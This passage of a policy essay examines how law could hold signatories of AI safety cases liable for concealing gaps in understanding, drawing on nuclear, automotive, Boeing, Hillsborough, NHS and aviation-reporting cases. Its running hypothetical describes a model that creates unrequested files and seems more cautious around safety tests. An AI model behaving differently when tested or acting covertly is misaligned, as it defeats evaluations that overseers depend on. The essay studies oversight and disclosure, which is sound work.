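Tsetis's experience may not have taught him this, because the law in his old industry works differently. He does not name a statute, but American food and drug law also covers dietary supplements, and under it executives can be convicted for failing to prevent a violation they had the authority to prevent, even if they did not know about it. The Supreme Court upheld that approach in *United States v. Park* in 1975. Ignorance does not protect an executive under such a rule, so she has good reason to worry about what is not on the list. If the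 rule required knowledge, she might prefer not to ask.

Supporters could reply by adopting the stricter rule for AI. But that rule could punish a careful director for a danger that nobody had the means to find, and Tsetis says he does not want that. A negligence rule would be a compromise, and his complaint about underfunded safety teams already suggests one. But it has the same weakness as James Reason's substitution test, because a court would compare the director with other directors, who may all be doing too little.

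A narrower duty would be easier to enforce. The law could require the signatory to read the safety case, ask for a list of every open hazard, and record what she decided about each. Enforcement would then depend on whether she had done these things, not on what she privately believed. This duty would have caught the failures at the Nimrod handover, but it would not catch a problem in the AI-written scoring code that nobody has looked for.

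### Whether subordinates will tell her

A signatory who wants to hear bad news also needs people willing to report it. Her engineers will know that a written warning could be used as evidence against her, and she may control their pay and promotion. She could discourage written warnings without threatening anyone, just by saying that she prefers to discuss such things in person.

A warning is useful to the signatory before she signs because she can still act on it. After the release, she has less reason to welcome the same warning, because it suggests that she approved something dangerous. Tsetis's claim that liability exposes problems early is therefore more convincing for the weeks before a release than for the years after it, when users may find faults that no test revealed.

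Supporters have a good answer to part of this. They would make it an offence to ignore or suppress a warning, protect the people who give one, and let them take it to someone other than the signatory. Military aviation's independent senior operator is a version of the last idea. These measures borrow heavily from just culture, which is reasonable because the person at the top can be held liable without extending liability to everyone beneath her.

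The line between protected and liable staff is harder to draw. The head of research in an AI company both reports problems to the director and vouches for his own team's work. If he is liable for what he vouches for, he may be as reluctant as the director to admit a gap. The duty-holder system deals with this by letting him pass the risk upwards in writing. That works only if his superior cannot refuse it, and if the person at the top, who cannot pass it on, has the power to stop the release.

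### Blaming the wrong person

An organisation can also use a named person as a scapegoat. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a website critical of Haddon-Cave, complains that he blamed one general for making 20% savings over four years but praised an earlier chief engineer who had been in post during three successive 28% cuts to the airworthiness budget. The site is partisan, and its figures would need checking. But the complaint shows that who gets blamed can depend heavily on where an investigator starts the story, and a mistake does more harm when the person blamed is also liable.

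In the 2013 speech, Haddon-Cave warned of "self-preservation" management, in which people who expect blame avoid decisions, hire outsiders unnecessarily, spread responsibility as widely as possible and use procedure to protect themselves. He thought this was making safety worse. A frightened director might commission five consultants' reports and follow every step of the company's process without understanding the model any better.

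He still wanted clearly identified duty holders, and the two positions are consistent. Someone who cannot delegate final responsibility gains less by spreading the work around, though she can still hide behind consultants unless the law judges her on the quality of her decision as well as the amount of documentation. She also needs authority that matches her responsibility. If the chief executive can overrule the director, or refuse to pay for the audit of the scoring code, the chief executive should sign the safety case.

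## The case for punishing concealment instead of ignorance

Supporters of just culture and of personal liability would both punish the director for deleting the unexplained files from the safety case. A third view treats hiding a known gap in understanding as the only offence, so failing to understand a system is not itself a crime.

Under the pure form of such a rule, liability does not depend on what the system does later. If the director lists the files and the model then causes a disaster, she is not liable for having failed to explain them. If she deletes them, she is liable even if nothing goes wrong. The statement "we cannot explain these files" is therefore her defence in a trial for concealment, although it would help the prosecution in a trial for recklessness.

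In practice, laws usually add a penalty for concealment to whatever liability already exists, so someone who discloses a gap can avoid the new penalty but still face the old ones. The EU's Regulation 376/2014 is a milder version, withdrawing protection from people who deliberately fail to report. California now forbids AI developers to make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Three older laws and one British bill show how much the details can vary.

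| Law | Trigger | Who is liable | State of mind | Maximum penalty | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Energy Reorganization Act, section 206 | Information reasonably indicating a serious nuclear safety defect or breach | Individual directors and responsible officers | Knowing and conscious failure to notify | Civil penalty, now over $350,000 per violation per day | A separate section protects employees who raise concerns |
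| US TREAD Act | False or missing safety reports about a vehicle defect that has killed or seriously injured someone | Any person responsible for the deception | Specific intention to mislead the regulator | 15 years in prison | Safe harbour for prompt correction |
| NHS duty of candour (England) | An unexpected incident that harms a patient or could do so | The care provider | None, but taking all reasonable steps is a defence | £2,500 fine | An apology is not in itself an admission of negligence |
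| UK bill, clause 5 | An official inquiry or investigation | Public authorities, officials and some private contractors | Intention to impede it or, for some duties, recklessness | Two years in prison | Exceptions for other legal restrictions, and a special route for secrets |
| UK bill, clause 12 | Serious dishonesty towards the public | Public authorities and officials | Intention or recklessness, in an act they knew or ought to have known was seriously improper | Two years in prison | Defence of reasonable excuse |

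### Nuclear directors who learn of a defect

The American nuclear rule is the closest existing model for safety-case signatories because it places a duty on individuals. Section 206, printed in the U.S. Code's *Compliance with safety regulations* (2022), applies to any "individual director, or responsible officer" of a firm that builds, owns, runs or supplies a regulated nuclear facility. These people must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) immediately if they obtain information reasonably indicating a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. They are excused only if they know that the NRC has already been adequately informed.

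The duty to give notice begins once the information would alert a reasonable officer, but only someone who "knowingly and consciously" fails to give notice has to pay a penalty. Virginia Tech's *RMS noncompliance* page reproduces that wording, and NRC's *Failure to notify* repeats it for directors and officers. An officer who reads an ambiguous test report and honestly decides that it is harmless may therefore have broken the rule but probably owes nothing.

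The NRC's Part 21 regulations set out how a company must tell the officer about a doubt. When engineers find that a part departs from its specification, the company has 60 days to work out whether this could be dangerous. If it can't finish in time, it must send the NRC an interim report. If it finds a danger, the company has five working days to tell a director or responsible officer, who then has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to follow up in writing.

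One clause deals directly with ignorance. If a supplier finds such a departure but cannot tell whether it is a defect, it has five working days to inform its customers so that they can evaluate the problem themselves, according to eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The supplier has done nothing wrong by being unable to tell, provided that it admits this.

An AI rule could copy the clause almost word for word. If the director's company could not say whether the unexplained files were dangerous, it would have a week to tell the hospitals and banks that use its model. Those customers might not be able to do much with the information, though. The operator of a nuclear plant often knows more than the supplier about what a valve has to do, whereas a hospital is unlikely to understand a model better than its developer, so the developer would probably have to tell a regulator or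 an outside laboratory as well.

A weakness of Part 21 is that the 60 days begin only when somebody completes the document that first identifies the problem. Under a similar rule, the engineer's spoken remark to the director that the model seems more cautious around safety tests would not start the clock. A company that discourages written notes could put off its duty for a long time.

The U.S. Code's *Violation of sections* adds a crime for directors, officers and employees of firms that build nuclear plants or supply their components. It applies when they knowingly and willfully break the rules and the violation significantly impairs an important component, or could have done so if undetected, even if nobody is hurt. Cases against individual officers under section 206 itself are hard to find, which could mean that officers comply or that the NRC struggles to prove what they knew.

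### A way back for people who have already lied

In 2000, after Firestone tyre failures on Ford Explorers killed more than a hundred people, Congress passed the TREAD Act. It made manufacturers send the road-safety regulator far more information about possible defects and raised the maximum sentence for some lies in those reports from five years to 15.

The Act also spares people the criminal penalty for filing a misleading report, or failing to file one, if they correct the record within a reasonable time, which the regulator later set at 30 days. This safe harbour applies only if they did not know at the time of the violation that it would result in a fatal or serious accident. A manager who left something out in a panic therefore has a good reason to admit it the following week. Without the safe harbour, he would have to keep hiding the omission to avoid punishment.

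The 30 days run from the date of the report or its due date. That is too short for a safety case, because engineers may need months to realise that a strange behaviour matters. By then, a signatory who played it down has lost her chance to correct the record safely. A window that opened when she learned the document was wrong would suit her better, but it would also give her a reason to be vague about when she learned it.

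Congress put such strict conditions on the crime that prosecutors have made little visible use of it. The defect must already have killed or seriously injured someone, so prosecutors cannot act until after the harm that honest reporting might have prevented. The Attorney General can act only if the Secretary of Transportation asks.

In 2015, prosecutors charged General Motors over ignition switches that could cut a car's power and disable its airbags. The company's compensation fund linked the switches to 124 deaths. Preet Bharara, the US attorney in Manhattan, explained that federal law did not make it a crime simply to sell a car with a deadly defect. Prosecutors instead used older laws against fraud and concealment, in effect applying the third view by charging the company with hiding the defect. General Motors paid $900 million under an agreement that deferred prosecution, and no individual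 was charged.

### Candour after something has gone wrong

England's duty of candour is easier to enforce than the American laws but much weaker. Since 2014, NHS organisations have had to promptly tell a patient or the family about an unexpected incident that caused or could cause significant harm. They must disclose everything they know so far, say what further enquiries they will make, and apologise. The duty now covers private providers too.

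In 2020, University Hospitals Plymouth became the first NHS trust to be prosecuted under the duty. A 91-year-old woman had died after an endoscopy, and the trust had not been open with her family or apologised in time. It paid about £12,500, mostly in legal costs, which is very little for an organisation with an annual budget in the hundreds of millions. Robert Francis, who led the public inquiry into appalling care at Stafford Hospital, had recommended in 2013 that directors and clinicians who deliberately misled patients should also face prosecution. The government put the new duty on organisations and left individual clinicians mainly to their professional regulators.

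The new British bill goes much further. It is popularly known as the Hillsborough Law, after the Sheffield football stadium where a crush killed 97 people in 1989. According to the UK government's *Duty of Candour Fact Sheet*, police were lying about the cause while the scale of the disaster was still becoming clear. An independent inquiry exposed the cover-up in 2012, AP (2026) reports, but the police watchdog did not conclude until 2025 that 12 officers would have faced gross misconduct proceedings. By then, all 12 had died or long since retired.

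The UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* would require authorities and officials to come forward if they have grounds to believe they hold information relevant to an inquiry. They would have to act "without favour to their own, or another person's, position" and correct any errors in their earlier statements. An official who never comes forward would commit an offence only if he meant to impede the inquiry. If the inquiry had formally directed him to help, recklessness would be enough.

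The duty would extend to private companies that were responsible for public health and safety, or that served a public authority under a direct contract. Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill* quotes the government's example of a company that supplies defective software, as in the Post Office scandal. A developer that sold a model directly to an NHS hospital might therefore have to tell an inquest everything it knew about the unexplained files. If the hospital bought the model through another company, the direct-contract condition might not cover the developer.

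The duty begins with an inquiry, usually after somebody has died. The director would not break it by deleting the files from her safety case, though she might by hiding the deletion from an inquest two years later. The separate offence of misleading the public does not require an inquiry, and a lie is enough if it could have caused harm, but the offence covers only public authorities and officials. Jones (2026), in *My QSD on Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, objected that it leaves out members of both houses of Parliament, including peers like her.

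Another part of the bill could discourage honesty. A holder of public office who recklessly breaches a duty to prevent death or serious injury faces up to 14 years in prison, but concealing information from the inquiry carries a maximum of only two. An official who fears that a candid answer would prove the breach might conceal information and risk the shorter sentence instead. The clauses that create these offences do not reduce the sentence for owning up.

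The Commons approved the bill unanimously in July 2026, after a dispute over the intelligence services had delayed it. Under the compromise, intelligence staff give secret information to the head of their service, who must pass it to the inquiry unless someone seeks legal restrictions on its disclosure or a different kind of inquiry. A similar route might suit a gap in an AI safety case that would help an attacker if it became public. UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026) records that the Lords scheduled their first main debate for 1 September. On 26 November, that page still listed the bill as before the Lords, with a current version dated 21 October. The details here come from the July text, so some may have changed.

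### Places where people can speak safely

A duty of candour obliges people to speak. It works well with a protected channel, which limits how others can use what they say, because people who must answer truthfully have less to fear if prosecutors and employers never see their answers.

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which has investigated patient safety in England since October 2023, does not assign blame. It can require people to give it information, and knowingly giving it false information is an offence. In return, the law forbids it to disclose most of what they tell it, an arrangement known as a "safe space". The High Court can order disclosure only if the interests of justice outweigh the likely damage to patient safety and to future investigations.

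People have to believe that what they tell investigators will stay protected. In July 2025, the government announced that it would move the investigations body into the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that prosecutes breaches of the duty of candour. A separate department with strict rules could keep the information from the prosecutors, but a nurse deciding how much to say may still notice that the investigators and the prosecutors work for the same organisation.

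Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, American hospitals can send reports and analyses to an outside patient safety organisation, and courts generally cannot obtain this material or admit it as evidence. A judge can allow it in a criminal case after examining it privately and finding that it contains evidence of a crime that is not reasonably available elsewhere. Hospitals may not penalise staff for reporting in good faith.

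The privilege does not cover the patient's original medical records. Without this limit, a hospital could keep embarrassing facts from victims by sending those facts to a patient safety organisation. Hospitals and patients have disputed where this limit lies. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not use the Act to withhold records of adverse incidents that patients had a right to see under the state's constitution.

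An AI law could make a similar distinction. The engineer's speculation about why the model seems cautious would be privileged if he sent it to an independent investigator, but the test logs would not be. The safety case itself is harder to classify. It is meant to persuade someone to approve a release, and that person has to see the gaps, so the privilege should not hide them from her.

### What happened when polluters could confess

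Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that report their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days, can avoid the part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness. It must still give up any money it made by breaking the law. The EPA also won't usually recommend prosecuting the company, but it reserves the right to recommend prosecuting individual managers and employees. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm and most repeat offences.

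*Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examined which facilities took up the offer. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. Legal immunity for the violations they disclosed also made reporting more likely. Fear of discovery and protection after disclosure both seemed to encourage reporting, roughly as the third view predicts.

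*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) compared facilities that reported their own violations with similar ones that did not. Besides getting smaller fines, those that reported went on to comply better with the law and improved their environmental performance, even though regulators were paying them less attention. Toffel and Short's earlier paper, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), found that companies with a poor record were less likely to keep a promise to police themselves, which suggests that they are the least likely to improve. Heavy surveillance made companies in general more likely to keep the promise.

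This is the best evidence for the third view, but companies chose whether to report, and those already planning to improve may have been more willing to do so. The comparison with similar facilities reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Another limitation is that the typical self-reported violation was minor and often concerned paperwork, as Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004).

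The policy is also a poor fit for gaps in understanding. A factory without a permit can apply for one, and it is easy to verify when the permit has been granted. The director cannot promise to explain the files within 60 days, because her engineers may never be able to explain them. An AI version of the policy would have to require something she can deliver, such as a restriction on how customers use the model while the investigation continues.

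### The Boeing pilot

In November 2016, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, was using a flight simulator when MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down, seemed to be operating at low speed. This surprised him, because he had understood that MCAS operated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and had told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) so. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

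Prosecutors later alleged that Forkner never corrected the record. The FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed left MCAS out of its final report, and airlines' manuals did not mention it. MCAS repeatedly forced down the noses of two of the aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021, a grand jury indicted Forkner for fraud.

In March 2022, a Texas jury took less than two hours to acquit Forkner of four charges. The judge had dismissed two others before trial. The case for concealment had looked strong because there was a written message, the regulator lacked the information, and Boeing had a motive, since it wanted to avoid expensive simulator training. Forkner's lawyers argued that the message was about a faulty simulator, that Boeing's engineers had not told him how they had changed MCAS, and that the government had made him a scapegoat.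 Jurors do not have to give reasons, so nobody can say which argument persuaded them.

Forkner dealt with the FAA group responsible for training, so the statements in question were his, although he neither designed MCAS nor decided how powerful it should be. Liability for misleading a regulator tends to fall on the person who writes the emails. The engineers who expanded the software had less to fear because it was not their job to describe it to the FAA group. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a conspiracy charge, and the agreement stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. Prosecutors charged no individual other than Forkner.

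In an AI company, the equivalent of Forkner might be the policy manager who answers a regulator's questions about the safety case. She would be easy to charge but might know less than anyone else at the company. Requiring the director to sign the safety case, and the director's staff to certify in writing that they have reported every unexplained behaviour to the director, would put the risk of prosecution closer to the people who have the information. It would also leave a record of who told whom, which was much of what the two sides disputed in Forkner's case.

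### Proving that someone hid something

The acquittal shows why concealment is generally hard to prove. A court can establish that a model caused harm, or that a safety case does not mention the files, without knowing what anyone was thinking. To convict the director of concealment, it usually has to find that she knew about the files, understood that they mattered and left them out on purpose. She could say that she thought they were trivial, and if two engineers had told her so, she might be right.

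People can also deceive without making a false statement. *The Whole Truth* (López, 2023) discusses the US Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Bronston v. United States*. A lawyer asked Samuel Bronston, a film producer, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a personal account. The court held that a misleading answer is not perjury if it is literally true, because the lawyer should have asked again.

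A safety case can mislead in the same way. "Our tests found no evidence of covert behaviour" may be true even if the tests could not have detected it. The British bill would deal better with this, because the dishonesty it punishes can consist of "falsehood, concealment, obfuscation or otherwise". But under a definition this broad, a signatory who writes badly may look like one who obfuscates, and she will have trouble proving that she was only unclear.

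Concealment can be punished only if someone discovers it, which can take years. The Hillsborough cover-up lasted 23 years, and engineers at General Motors knew about problems with the ignition switch for about a decade before the recall. In both cases, and in Boeing's, investigators looked for concealment because people had died. If that is usual, a law against concealment would mostly catch people whose systems cause harm, and a signatory who hid a gap but whose system caused no harm would usually escape prosecution. In practice, the law would then work much like outcome liability, except that prosecutors would also have to prove concealment.

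To find concealment before anything goes wrong, an inspector could choose a few released models at random each year, read the engineers' messages and test logs, and compare them with the signed safety case. Short and Toffel found that recent enforcement encouraged confession, which gives some reason to think that this would work. The inspectorate would have to compete with the companies it inspects to hire people who can tell an important omission from a trivial one.

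Even good inspectors can find only what somebody knew, and a rule that punishes people for hiding what they know may give the director a reason not to commission the audit of the scoring code.

### Too many caveats

A frightened signatory can also protect herself by disclosing everything. If the law punishes omission but not excess, she can add a sentence for every conceivable doubt, and no prosecutor can say she left something out. The director might write that "large models may behave in ways that their developers do not fully understand." This is true, and it arguably covers the files, the caution around safety tests and anything the audit might have found, but the person approving the release would learn almost nothing from it.

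Disclosing more gaps can also make a dangerous one harder to find, even though a lawyer could defend the longer list as more candid. Suppose a reviewer has time to investigate ten gaps properly. If the safety case lists ten and one is dangerous, she will investigate it. If it lists 200 and nothing distinguishes them, her chance of investigating the dangerous one is one in 20.

Something similar has happened to the labels on American medicines. Jon Duke, Jeff Friedlin and Patrick Ryan analysed more than 5,000 of them in 2011 and found that the average label listed about 70 possible side effects, and one listed 525. Manufacturers have a legal reason to include a side effect even if the evidence for it is weak, and little reason to remove one. Doctors have to search through these long lists to find the few side effects that matter.

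*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, models how fines affect the reports that banks must make about customers they suspect of money laundering. A government agency uses the reports to decide what to investigate, and a bank that fails to report real laundering pays a fine. Raising the fine at first produces more useful reports. Beyond a certain point, banks start reporting transactions they barely suspect, and the agency can no longer tell which reports to take seriously. American data seemed to fit the model. Takáts's remedies included lower fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

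In 1976, the US Supreme Court had to decide which facts companies must disclose to shareholders before a vote. It worried that a low threshold would lead managers to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information", so it limited the duty to facts that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider important.

A similar threshold would help with safety cases, but someone has to apply it, and a signatory who fears prosecution will include the doubtful items anyway. The law would also have to treat vagueness as a kind of concealment. American courts have partly done this. In 2018, Google discovered that a fault in its social network had exposed users' private data, but its parent company, Alphabet, kept telling investors that such problems might occur. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue, because a warning that something could happen may be misleading if it already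 has. By the same reasoning, a director who writes that "models may behave unexpectedly" would be misleading readers if she knows that her company's model already does.

The British bill also requires an official who gives an inquiry information that is likely to be particularly significant to draw attention to it, so he could not comply by delivering 40,000 pages with the important one in the middle. A similar duty could require a signatory to rank the gaps she discloses and name the few that worry her most. If an accident then resulted from a gap she had ranked 150th, a court could ask what her engineers had told her about it.

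A fixed form would make it harder to be vague. For each gap, the signatory would state what her engineers observed, how often, what they did to explain it and which claim in the safety case depends on the answer. The entry for the files might read: "In 14 of 2,000 long programming tasks, the model created a file nobody requested. Two engineers investigated for three weeks and found no cause. Our claim that the model does not act covertly assumes that the files are harmless." A reviewer could act on this entry, and an inspector could check it against the logs.

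A specific entry about what is not understood would also be far more useful than a vague one to anyone suing the director after an accident. A legislature that wants her to write the specific one would have to limit how courts can use it against her, at least when she wrote it before the release and the person approving the model had read it.

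## Does fear of punishment reduce reporting? Evidence from aviation and healthcare

A law that limited how courts could use the director's admissions would deprive accident victims of some evidence. That loss is justified only if people like her withhold information for fear of punishment. Nobody has tested this on safety-case signatories, but controllers, pilots, nurses and doctors have worked under both harsh and lenient rules for decades, and researchers have counted what they reported.

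The number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that staff notice and the share of those that they report, so reports can rise even when incidents fall. Suppose staff at an airport notice every incident. In one year there are 100 incidents and staff report 30% of them, which makes 30 reports. Some years later there are 60 incidents and staff report 80%, which makes 48. Reports have risen by 60% although incidents have fallen by 40%. If staff had still reported only 30%, 48 reports would have meant 160 incidents. Researchers need a separate measure of incidents to tell these cases apart, and few have one.

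### Denmark's 2001 law

Supporters of protection for people who report incidents often point to Denmark, where reporting fell and later rose. In 1997, the freedom of information act forced the Danish aviation regulator to release the contents of incident reports. Airlines objected, and by 1998 the regulator was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the regulator's directors (Christensen, 2007). Christensen mentions no increase in punishment. Publicity alone may have discouraged reporting, although published reports could also reach prosecutors.

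In 2000, the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television why his members were not reporting incidents. Parliament changed the law the following year. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an entry in an online encyclopaedia of aviation safety, describes the rules. Pilots, controllers and mechanics must report incidents or risk a fine. Anyone who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline unless the incident involved an accident, sabotage, substance abuse or gross negligence. Breaching the reporter's confidentiality is an offence. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller stays immune only by reporting it too, so neither gains by waiting for the other to report.

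According to Peter Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at the Danish air traffic control provider Naviair, controllers filed 980 reports in the first year after the law, compared with 15 the year before. GAIN Working Group E repeats these figures, but they may not be comparable. Controllers also reported 40 to 50 losses of separation, in which aircraft come too close together, and the earlier figure for those was 15 as well. Either controllers had reported almost nothing else before the law, or the old total left out other kinds of incident. The roughly threefold rise in reported losses of separation is the safer figure to quote.

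Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. Some of this may have been a recovery. If pilots' reports had halved after 1997 and stayed at that level, a 75% increase would have brought them back to only 88% of their 1996 level. The higher numbers lasted, however. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and was still averaging about 3,700 a year in early 2007.

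Denmark is good evidence that the changes it made together increased reporting, but much weaker evidence about the effect of any one of them, including immunity. Denmark also introduced a fine for failing to report. Naviair wrote to every controller, held briefings, introduced electronic reporting, set up a new investigation department and began telling people who filed reports what it had found. Any of these could have increased reporting without immunity. Controllers did raise worries about confidentiality and punishment in the briefings, which suggests that both mattered to them.

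It is even harder to establish whether flying became safer. Christensen gives yearly counts of runway incursions (an aircraft or vehicle on a runway when it should not be there) in Danish private aviation from 2002 to 2006: 23, 52, 31, 18 and 9. Reports had helped the regulator trace the problem mainly to one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, and the regulator ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. The fall after 2003 is encouraging, but the figures seem to come from the reporting system itself. The count may have jumped to 52 because the campaign taught pilots to recognise incursions, and it may have fallen partly because they lost interest in reporting them. An undated FlightGlobal editorial claims that safety has improved in countries with just-culture reporting, but it gives no figures.

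### Dutch controllers and Dutch pilots

In the Netherlands, by contrast, the threat of prosecution grew. On 10 December 1998, in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, a trainee controller cleared a Delta Air Lines jet for take-off while a truck was towing a Boeing 747 across the runway. The Delta pilots saw the 747 and stopped in time. Investigators found that buttons on a new control panel were ambiguous, the assistant controller had no ground-radar screen, and the instructor was also supervising the tower.

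Two years later, a prosecutor charged all three. In August 2001, a judge acquitted the assistant and gave the other two a fine of about $450 or 20 days in jail. In 2002, an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment. The halving of controllers' reports that Dekker cites stems from this near miss. SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* (2022) describes the drop as occurring over the years of the proceedings.

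Other accounts date the fall differently. LVNL (2024), the Dutch air traffic control provider, says reports fell sharply after the convictions in 2002. Hans Houtman's master's thesis, *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code* (2009), puts the dip in 2001 and includes a graph of the yearly totals. If the fall began in 2001, the appeal court's verdict the following year can't have caused it. The charges or the first trial could have, which would fit Houtman's hypothesis that an investigation is enough to stop people reporting, whatever the court decides.

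Houtman also asked two Dutch airlines whether their pilots had started reporting less. Both airlines had had accidents that led to judicial investigations, and in one case to a prosecution. Both said they had seen no fall in reporting, although one had a dip in 2003 that it could not connect with an investigation. That airline attributed a later rise to a campaign for more reporting. Houtman suggests, without having tested it, that controllers reacted more strongly because they work alongside many colleagues on each shift and talk to one another, whereas a pilot spends the day with one other pilot.

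He concludes that tougher use of criminal law reduced reporting in some fields. But in his 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires, people seldom gave fear of prosecution as their first reason for staying silent. They also mentioned shame and the trouble of filling in a report, and many did not know their legal position well enough to be afraid. One young pilot, asked to imagine a collision, was appalled to learn that reporting it honestly could lead to her arrest. One might have expected him to find that prosecution does great harm, since he had spent about 20 years in the Dutch aviation police before joining LVNL, and Dekker supervised his thesis.

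His interviewees also tended to report incidents that the aircraft's recorders or radar would reveal anyway. This suggests that people stay silent most often about things nobody else could discover.

LVNL now has an understanding with prosecutors, who in principle act only on intent or gross negligence and meet the industry four times a year to discuss cases. It says that its reporting culture is excellent and that there have been no prosecutions in Dutch commercial aviation for more than ten years. It also describes the fall after the Schiphol case as one of the few reported examples among air traffic control providers of a prosecution damaging reporting. This is a candid statement, because LVNL had campaigned for protection. Either such falls are rare or providers seldom publish them.

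### Swiss convictions without a measured effect

Swiss courts have since convicted Swiss controllers. In 2011, a controller at Zurich cleared two aircraft to take off on crossing runways, and one pilot noticed and stopped. A lower court acquitted the controller in 2016, a higher court convicted him in 2018, and the federal court acquitted him in 2019, according to a timeline by Gurt (2022). Media pressure had contributed to him losing his job in the tower long before any verdict, according to SKYbrary's *Just Culture in Switzerland*.

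A second case concerned a near miss in 2013. VISCHER's *Conviction of air traffic controller* (2019) traces it to a confusion between two Ryanair aircraft, one of which came too close to a Portuguese airliner. Warning systems worked and nobody was hurt. In June 2019, the federal court upheld the controller's conviction for negligent disruption of public transport. AINonline's *ATC Reps Warn of Safety Fallout from Swiss Court Ruling* (2019) reports that this was the first legally binding conviction of a Swiss controller. ATC Network's *Federal Court rejects appeal by air traffic controller* carries a statement from his employer, Skyguide, that he had reported the incident openly. In 2025, a third controller received a suspended fine for negligent homicide over the crash of a fighter jet in 2016, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss military jet crash*.

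If prosecution deters reporting, Swiss reports should have fallen. Skyguide warned in December 2018 that high reporting rates "may well decline" (reprinted in Airscope's *Conviction of air traffic controller endangers safety culture*), but neither Skyguide nor the regulator seems to have published a before-and-after comparison. Keusch (2022), from the regulator, put the total for Swiss aviation at about 10,500 reports a year, of which at most 0.5% led to administrative or penal proceedings. A total that high makes a general collapse unlikely, but reports from controllers, who file only some of the total, could still have fallen.

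### What American pilots get for reporting

In the United States, filing a report can reduce a pilot's penalty. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1975 and soon handed it to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. Christensen traces the idea to a December 1974 crash near Washington that killed 92 people. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake a few weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached the pilots who died.

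A pilot sends NASA a short form. NASA removes the names and returns a dated strip as proof that she filed it. If the FAA later finds that she broke a rule, it can record the violation but will not fine her or suspend her licence, provided that she:

- sent the report within ten days;
- did not break the rule deliberately;
- was not involved in a crime or an accident, and was qualified to fly;
- has had no other violation in the past five years.

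The protection covers the pilot as well as her report. Even if the FAA learns of her mistake from radar, she can avoid the penalty by showing the strip that proves she filed it. Staying silent therefore gains her little and may lead to a suspension.

Houtman puts the total at more than 30,000 reports a year, and some recent years have had over 100,000. A protected scheme can therefore attract many reports for decades, but we can't tell how many pilots would have reported without the protection, because no comparable scheme ran beforehand. NASA warns against using the totals to estimate how often things go wrong, since pilots choose what to report. Some pilots probably report mainly to get the strip.

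### Engineers who sign for aircraft

The aviation workers who most resemble safety-case signatories are licensed maintenance engineers, who certify that an aircraft is fit to return to service. They have reason to worry about liability. After a Helios Airways crash near Athens killed 121 people in 2005, a Greek court convicted the certifying engineer of manslaughter, and he had to appeal to clear his name.

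*Procedural justice for all?* (Woodlock, 2019) surveyed engineers in Sweden, Norway and Portugal, which all apply the same European reporting rules, and analysed the answers of 187 who worked for airlines. About a third of the Portuguese never used their employer's reporting system, compared with 3% in each of the other countries. The Portuguese also said they worried more often about legal consequences when writing reports. On a scale from one (never) to four (always), they averaged 2.3, the Swedes 1.7 and the Norwegians 1.6.

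This suggests that fear reduces reporting, but Portuguese and Scandinavian engineers may differ in many other ways, such as how far they trust managers or how their employers handle reports. Only 19% of the engineers who received the survey replied. Legal anxiety hardly mattered in Woodlock's statistical model, but the model predicts support for aviation rules and authorities, not how often engineers report. The engineers also ranked fear of being punished for *not* reporting as their least important reason to report, but that doesn't show whether fear of being punished for reporting keeps them quiet.

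The anxiety scores may leave out the most frightened engineers. Of the 61 Portuguese engineers, 22 have no score, and about 21 never file reports. Many of these are probably the same people, since someone who never writes a report can't easily say how anxious he feels while writing one. If so, Woodlock measured anxiety mainly among engineers who do report.

### Hospital units with more recorded errors

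Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) shows the trouble with counting reports. She studied eight nursing units in two American hospitals, expecting the better-led ones to make fewer drug errors. Over six months, investigators reviewed patients' charts and spoke to staff to find errors. But the units whose nurses rated their managers and teamwork highest had the most recorded errors.

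Good managers presumably do not cause mistakes, so Edmondson suspected that they made mistakes easier to admit. To test this, she sent in a colleague who did not know the units' ratings or error counts. He found that nurses in some units talked openly about mistakes, while those in others expected blame. His assessment of each unit's openness correlated closely with the number of errors it had recorded.

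The study gives strong reason not to judge a hospital, or an AI company, by how few problems it records. It is weaker evidence about fear of the law, since these nurses were mostly afraid of their managers, not prosecutors. Eight units are also too few to separate the effect of fear from that of other differences between good and bad managers, and nobody knows how many errors each unit made.

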